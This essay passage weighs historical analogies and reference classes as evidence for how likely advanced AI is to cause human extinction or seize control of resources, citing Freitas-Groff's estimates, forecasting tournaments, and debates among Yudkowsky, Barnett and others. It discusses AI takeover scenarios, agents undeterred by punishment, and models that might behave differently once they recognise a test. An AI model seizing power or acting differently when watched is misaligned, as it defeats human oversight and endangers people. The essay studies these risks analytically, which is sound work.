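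Companies and governments know more and can do more than any individual, and most people live safely among them. But some have been dangerous. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a private business, ruled much of India with an army of over 200,000 men, larger than Britain's own. Because organisations consist of people, they cannot be indifferent to whether humans exist, and their soldiers and clerks can refuse orders, as many of the Company's soldiers did when they rebelled in 1857. An AI agent that needed no human staff would lack both restraints, so comparing AI with organisations probably makes it look safer than it is.

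### An attempt to put numbers on the comparisons

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, uses historical frequencies to estimate how likely an AI with superhuman general abilities would be to wipe out humanity, and what share of humanity's resources it would come to control. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of these frequencies and sorted them into six classes. He called the work rough and knew of no earlier attempt to do this for such an AI. The results are priors, or starting points that people should adjust when they have more specific evidence.

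These are his weighted averages for the first fifty years after such an AI appears.

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI would control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other threats that might cause extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
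| Defects in cars, drugs and other products | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | Not estimated | 20% |

The estimate for intelligent species starts from the fact that about half of the world's large animal species died out soon after modern humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, so he divided a half by eight, which gives about 6 per cent. Dividing by the 450 or so species of primate gives about 0.1 per cent. He included all of these figures in his average, along with the effects of invasive mammals on island birds.

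Whether to divide by eight is probably the most important choice in the exercise. Dividing makes sense for someone who knows only that a clever new species has appeared. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Freitas-Groff cites, points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. But a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at nearly everything, including whatever let humans rather than gorillas take over the planet. For such a system, one half, without the division, looks like the closer match.

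He also had to decide how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the mammoths and giant sloths. If AI caused extinctions no faster than humans did, the chance of extinction within fifty years would be close to zero. If the pace depended on the amount of computation, fifty years would be more than enough for AI to do everything humans have done. He weighted the two possibilities equally.

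Suppose people have made *n* inventions that could plausibly have ended humanity, and none did. Freitas-Groff started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral assumption about the unknown risk per invention. The estimated risk from the next invention is then 1/(2 + 2*n*). With nine earlier inventions, it is 1/20, or 5 per cent.

Humanity's survival of nine inventions is weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 40 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1 per cent chance of surviving all nine. One set of estimates also varies with how one counts cases, from 0.6 per cent if each dangerous invention is a separate case to 6.3 per cent under a stricter definition. People can only count inventions in a world where humanity survived them, so they would see a clean record even if the risk had been high.

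To combine the classes, he gave most weight to the comparison with intelligent species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. He averaged the estimates in two ways, which give very different results when the estimates are this far apart. If one class gives 50 per cent and another gives 0.001 per cent, the ordinary average is about 25 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters often prefer because it gives more weight to very small numbers, is about 0.3 per cent.

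Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable ways of choosing and combining the classes of past cases put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. Estimates of the share of current human resources that AI would control range from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of 16 and 26 per cent. He inferred that AI is much more likely to gain great power than to kill everyone, that the worry about extinction does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and that most of the classes do not support a chance of doom above 50 per cent.

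A range that wide mostly reflects disagreement about which cases are relevant. It also leaves out most of the violence this history covers. For example, a war that killed a billion people would not count as extinction. Freitas-Groff considered including indigenous peoples who have vanished but decided against it because many were absorbed into other societies, so his six classes contain no case like Tasmania. The classes also don't distinguish a peaceful handover of power from a violent seizure if AI ends up with the same share.

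In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, to debate AI risk with specialists for several months. The typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the typical AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Debate hardly narrowed the gap. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a separate prize of $75,000 and described the results as the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. Both estimates fall within Freitas-Groff's range, which is wide enough to include almost every estimate that anyone takes seriously.

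### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky has long thought that comparing AI with past cases is mostly useless. He calls the usual argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps proposing its favourite class of past cases and neither has to think about how AI would work. The economist Robin Hanson compares AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and so expects many competing AIs. Yudkowsky says he has never persuaded Hanson to drop this comparison. Kurzweil compares AI to technologies that have improved at a steady exponential rate and made people better off. Yudkowsky traces this way of arguing back to Socrates, who argued in Plato's *Phaedo* that the living must come from the dead, because opposites such as sleeping and waking always come from each other.

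Yudkowsky's test for using past cases as a guide is that the new case should be at least as similar to the old cases as they are to each other. He accepts that past years are a good guide to how long Christmas shopping will take, because this year's shopping is about as similar to last year's as last year's was to the year before. The meetings between Europeans and the peoples of Tasmania, Mexico and Namibia fail this test as a guide to AI. In all of them, both sides were mortal, needed food and could have children together, and AI would differ in all three respects. The other three classes fail for similar reasons.

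One of his readers objected that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers also looked revolutionary, but economic growth and the gradual decline in violence continued much as before, so AI would probably not change them either. This argument depends on a list that leaves out farming. Farmers' skeletons show about three times as many violent deaths as those of earlier foragers, so at least one invention seems to have reversed the trend for thousands of years. The argument also assumes that war has declined, which Clauset's work leaves in doubt.

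Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky was choosing a reference class himself. Saying that a problem is so unusual that one must reason from its details puts it in the class of problems where such reasoning works best, and people who reasoned that way about the future have often been wrong. Freitas-Groff agrees that nobody should use a reference class to end a discussion. But he thinks some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. In his results, people who think mainly of what humans did to other animals should worry the most.

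Yudkowsky's test is incomplete because nobody can apply it without some idea of what causes the outcome. How alike two things are depends on the purpose of the comparison. AI agents resemble humans if the question is whether they can negotiate a treaty, since both can use language, but much less if the question is whether the fear of prison would restrain them.

### Picking the animal that fits the argument

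Barnett usually disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI, but he too dislikes most analogies. In 2024 he listed ten that people had used to describe the risk, including an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He mainly objects that people choose them selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but dangerous when grown. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever, which also grows up among people. The main reason to prefer the chimpanzee is that it supports her conclusion.

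Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but people invented contraception, and some writers infer that AI systems will also abandon the goals that their training rewarded. Barnett accepts that this comparison shows misaligned AI is possible, but denies that it shows how likely it is. One could instead compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime, which often does shape lasting values. Barnett argues that anyone estimating a probability from past cases should look for all the relevant ones, not only those that give the impression they want.

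A critic replied that Barnett's expectations were also based on analogy. Barnett had described his picture of helpful AI agents as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The critic said this assumed that the future would resemble the past few years, and that Barnett gave no detailed model to support the assumption. Another critic suggested that writers present analogies in pairs that support opposite conclusions, then explain which is closer and why.

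Barnett himself used several analogies when he argued with Yudkowsky that same year, including workers who trade with billionaires and the safety of unarmed Costa Rica. This need not be inconsistent. One example such as Costa Rica is enough to refute the claim that the strong always rob the weak, but it cannot show how often the strong refrain from doing so.

### Whether AI can be exempt from history

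Rejecting every comparison goes too far. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, argues that this makes many predictions of disaster impossible to refute. For example, people have controlled enslaved populations for thousands of years, so one might expect them to control AI. The usual answer is that enslaved people had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more alien and more capable. Similarly, when someone points out that a shortage of chips limits how fast AI can improve itself, the answer is that a clever enough system would find a way around it.

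AgentMa describes how defenders of the theory protect it by treating superintelligence as outside any sample of known cases, assuming that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and leaving the system so vague that it can differ from past cases in whatever way they need. As a result, no evidence from history or present AI can count against the theory. According to the essay, this explains why well-informed people who know the same facts can put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

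The charge is fair when "AI is different" is the whole argument, but much weaker when someone names the difference and explains what should follow from it. For example, the claim that punishment deters a program with many copies less than it deters a person has definite implications for which AI agents would respond to penalties, and researchers could look for evidence against it. A reader of the essay added that electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but this doesn't show that AI won't, because there is a much clearer way AI could do it.

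AgentMa also argues that if historians cannot agree on what ended slavery, even with full archives, nobody should trust an armchair prediction about a machine that has never existed. The same argument applies to optimists, since someone who doesn't know what ended slavery or reduced murder cannot be confident that the same causes will protect people from AI.

### Carrying over causes instead of outcomes

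Instead of comparing whole cases, we can find out what produced peace and ask whether it would do so again. Doctors have a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. In a 2008 book, the philosopher Daniel Steel examined how such reasoning could work. His running example, according to Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is the cancer risk from aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on peanuts and maize.

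Aflatoxins readily cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers who want to know whether people are in danger have to decide which animal people resemble. They could compare how the poison works in all three species, but if they already knew how it worked in humans, they wouldn't need to study the animals. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any solution must explain how to judge that an animal is a suitable model when little is known about people, and how an animal can be informative even though it differs from people in ways that affect the result.

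Steel's solution is to trace the process in animals step by step, then compare only the steps where a difference is likely to matter. Rats and mice both turn aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA, but mice have an enzyme that disposes of this substance much faster. Researchers can check that step in human liver tissue, where it works more like it does in rats. This avoids the circle because they do not need to know everything about human livers. Sometimes they need to check only a single late step. For example, they can just measure the amount of damaged DNA if every earlier difference would show up there.

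One method is to look for the conditions that each cause of peace depends on. Law, for example, depends on identifying and punishing offenders. Both steps are doubtful for a program with many copies, and we can see this without knowing much else about how it thinks. A later step is whether the agent refrains from attacking, which researchers can observe in staged tests.

But researchers had human liver tissue to examine, and people had been eating mouldy peanuts for centuries, whereas there is no superintelligence to examine. Tests on present models give evidence about those models and perhaps their near successors, provided the models do not recognise that they are being tested. Steel's method can identify the steps to worry about in a much more capable system, but we cannot check them yet.

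### What else a cause needs

Even a well-understood cause can fail to have the same effect in a new place. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) discusses a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that gave food and health care to poor families and taught pregnant women how to feed their children better. It covered the districts with the worst nutrition, which had a rural population of about 9 million. Malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited this and similar programmes with half to three-quarters of the improvement. Bangladesh then copied the Tamil Nadu programme.

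The copy in Bangladesh did not work. According to *Making your policy work for you*, a report of a talk by Cartwright, men there buy the household's food, and in many extended families the mother-in-law decides who gets it, so teaching the mother changed little. Cartwright calls the other things a cause needs to have its effect "support factors". In Tamil Nadu, one support factor was that mothers controlled what their children ate. The evaluators had no reason to mention this because it was normal there.

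A more abstract description of the cause might have applied more widely. "Teaching mothers improves children's diets" was false in Bangladesh, but "teaching whoever controls the food improves children's diets" may have been true in both places. The causes of peace can also be described more abstractly. "Attackers spare people whose willing work they cannot replace" fits many of the same cases as "trade prevents war", which seems to apply to machines too. But the more abstract description implies that trade will stop protecting people when machines can replace them.

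Finding the right description before the failure is difficult. Dozens of rules fit the history of European trade equally well and differ only in what they predict for cases that have not happened. Some support factors were also so constant that no historian would think to list them. Every ruler, merchant and robber needed to sleep, was born helpless to a human mother, and could not make a copy of himself. If any of these traits helped to keep the peace, we could not tell from human history, because there are no people without them to compare.

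### Only one history

The causes also grew together. Suppose that each century, state power and trade both grew by one unit and the homicide rate fell by 6 per 100,000 people. If a unit of state power lowers the rate by *a* and a unit of trade lowers it by *b*, the record shows only that *a* + *b* = 6. State power may have caused the whole decline, or trade may have, or each may have caused half.

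Despite this uncertainty, the forecast would be 6 in every case for another human society in which courts and trade grew at the same pace. For AI agents that courts could restrain but that had no need to trade with people, the forecast could be anything from 0 to 6. It might also be 0 if courts and trade reduce violence only in combination. Merchants needed judges to enforce their contracts, and kings paid the judges partly with taxes on merchants.

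The histories of dozens of countries are not dozens of separate cases, because the countries copied each other's laws, and their people read the same books and fought in the same wars. The scientist Francis Galton made this objection in 1888 to a study that compared customs in hundreds of societies. He said that if neighbours had borrowed a custom from each other, the study was counting one case many times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

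Some events separate one cause from the others, such as the Montreal police strike and the medieval trade of the Indian ports that Jha studied. They are much better evidence about a single cause than the long decline is, but they are small and local, and they cannot show what would happen if one cause disappeared everywhere for a century.

Researchers can run a small society of AI agents hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, which historians cannot do with human societies. Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models with and without contracts. They could just as easily have removed the contracts halfway through, or let one agent grow ten times as strong as the rest. The agents in such experiments are playing for points and could not overpower the people running the test, so the results may not carry over to agents with real power. But the experiments study AI agents rather than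 humans, and they can test separately the causes that arose in the same century in human history.
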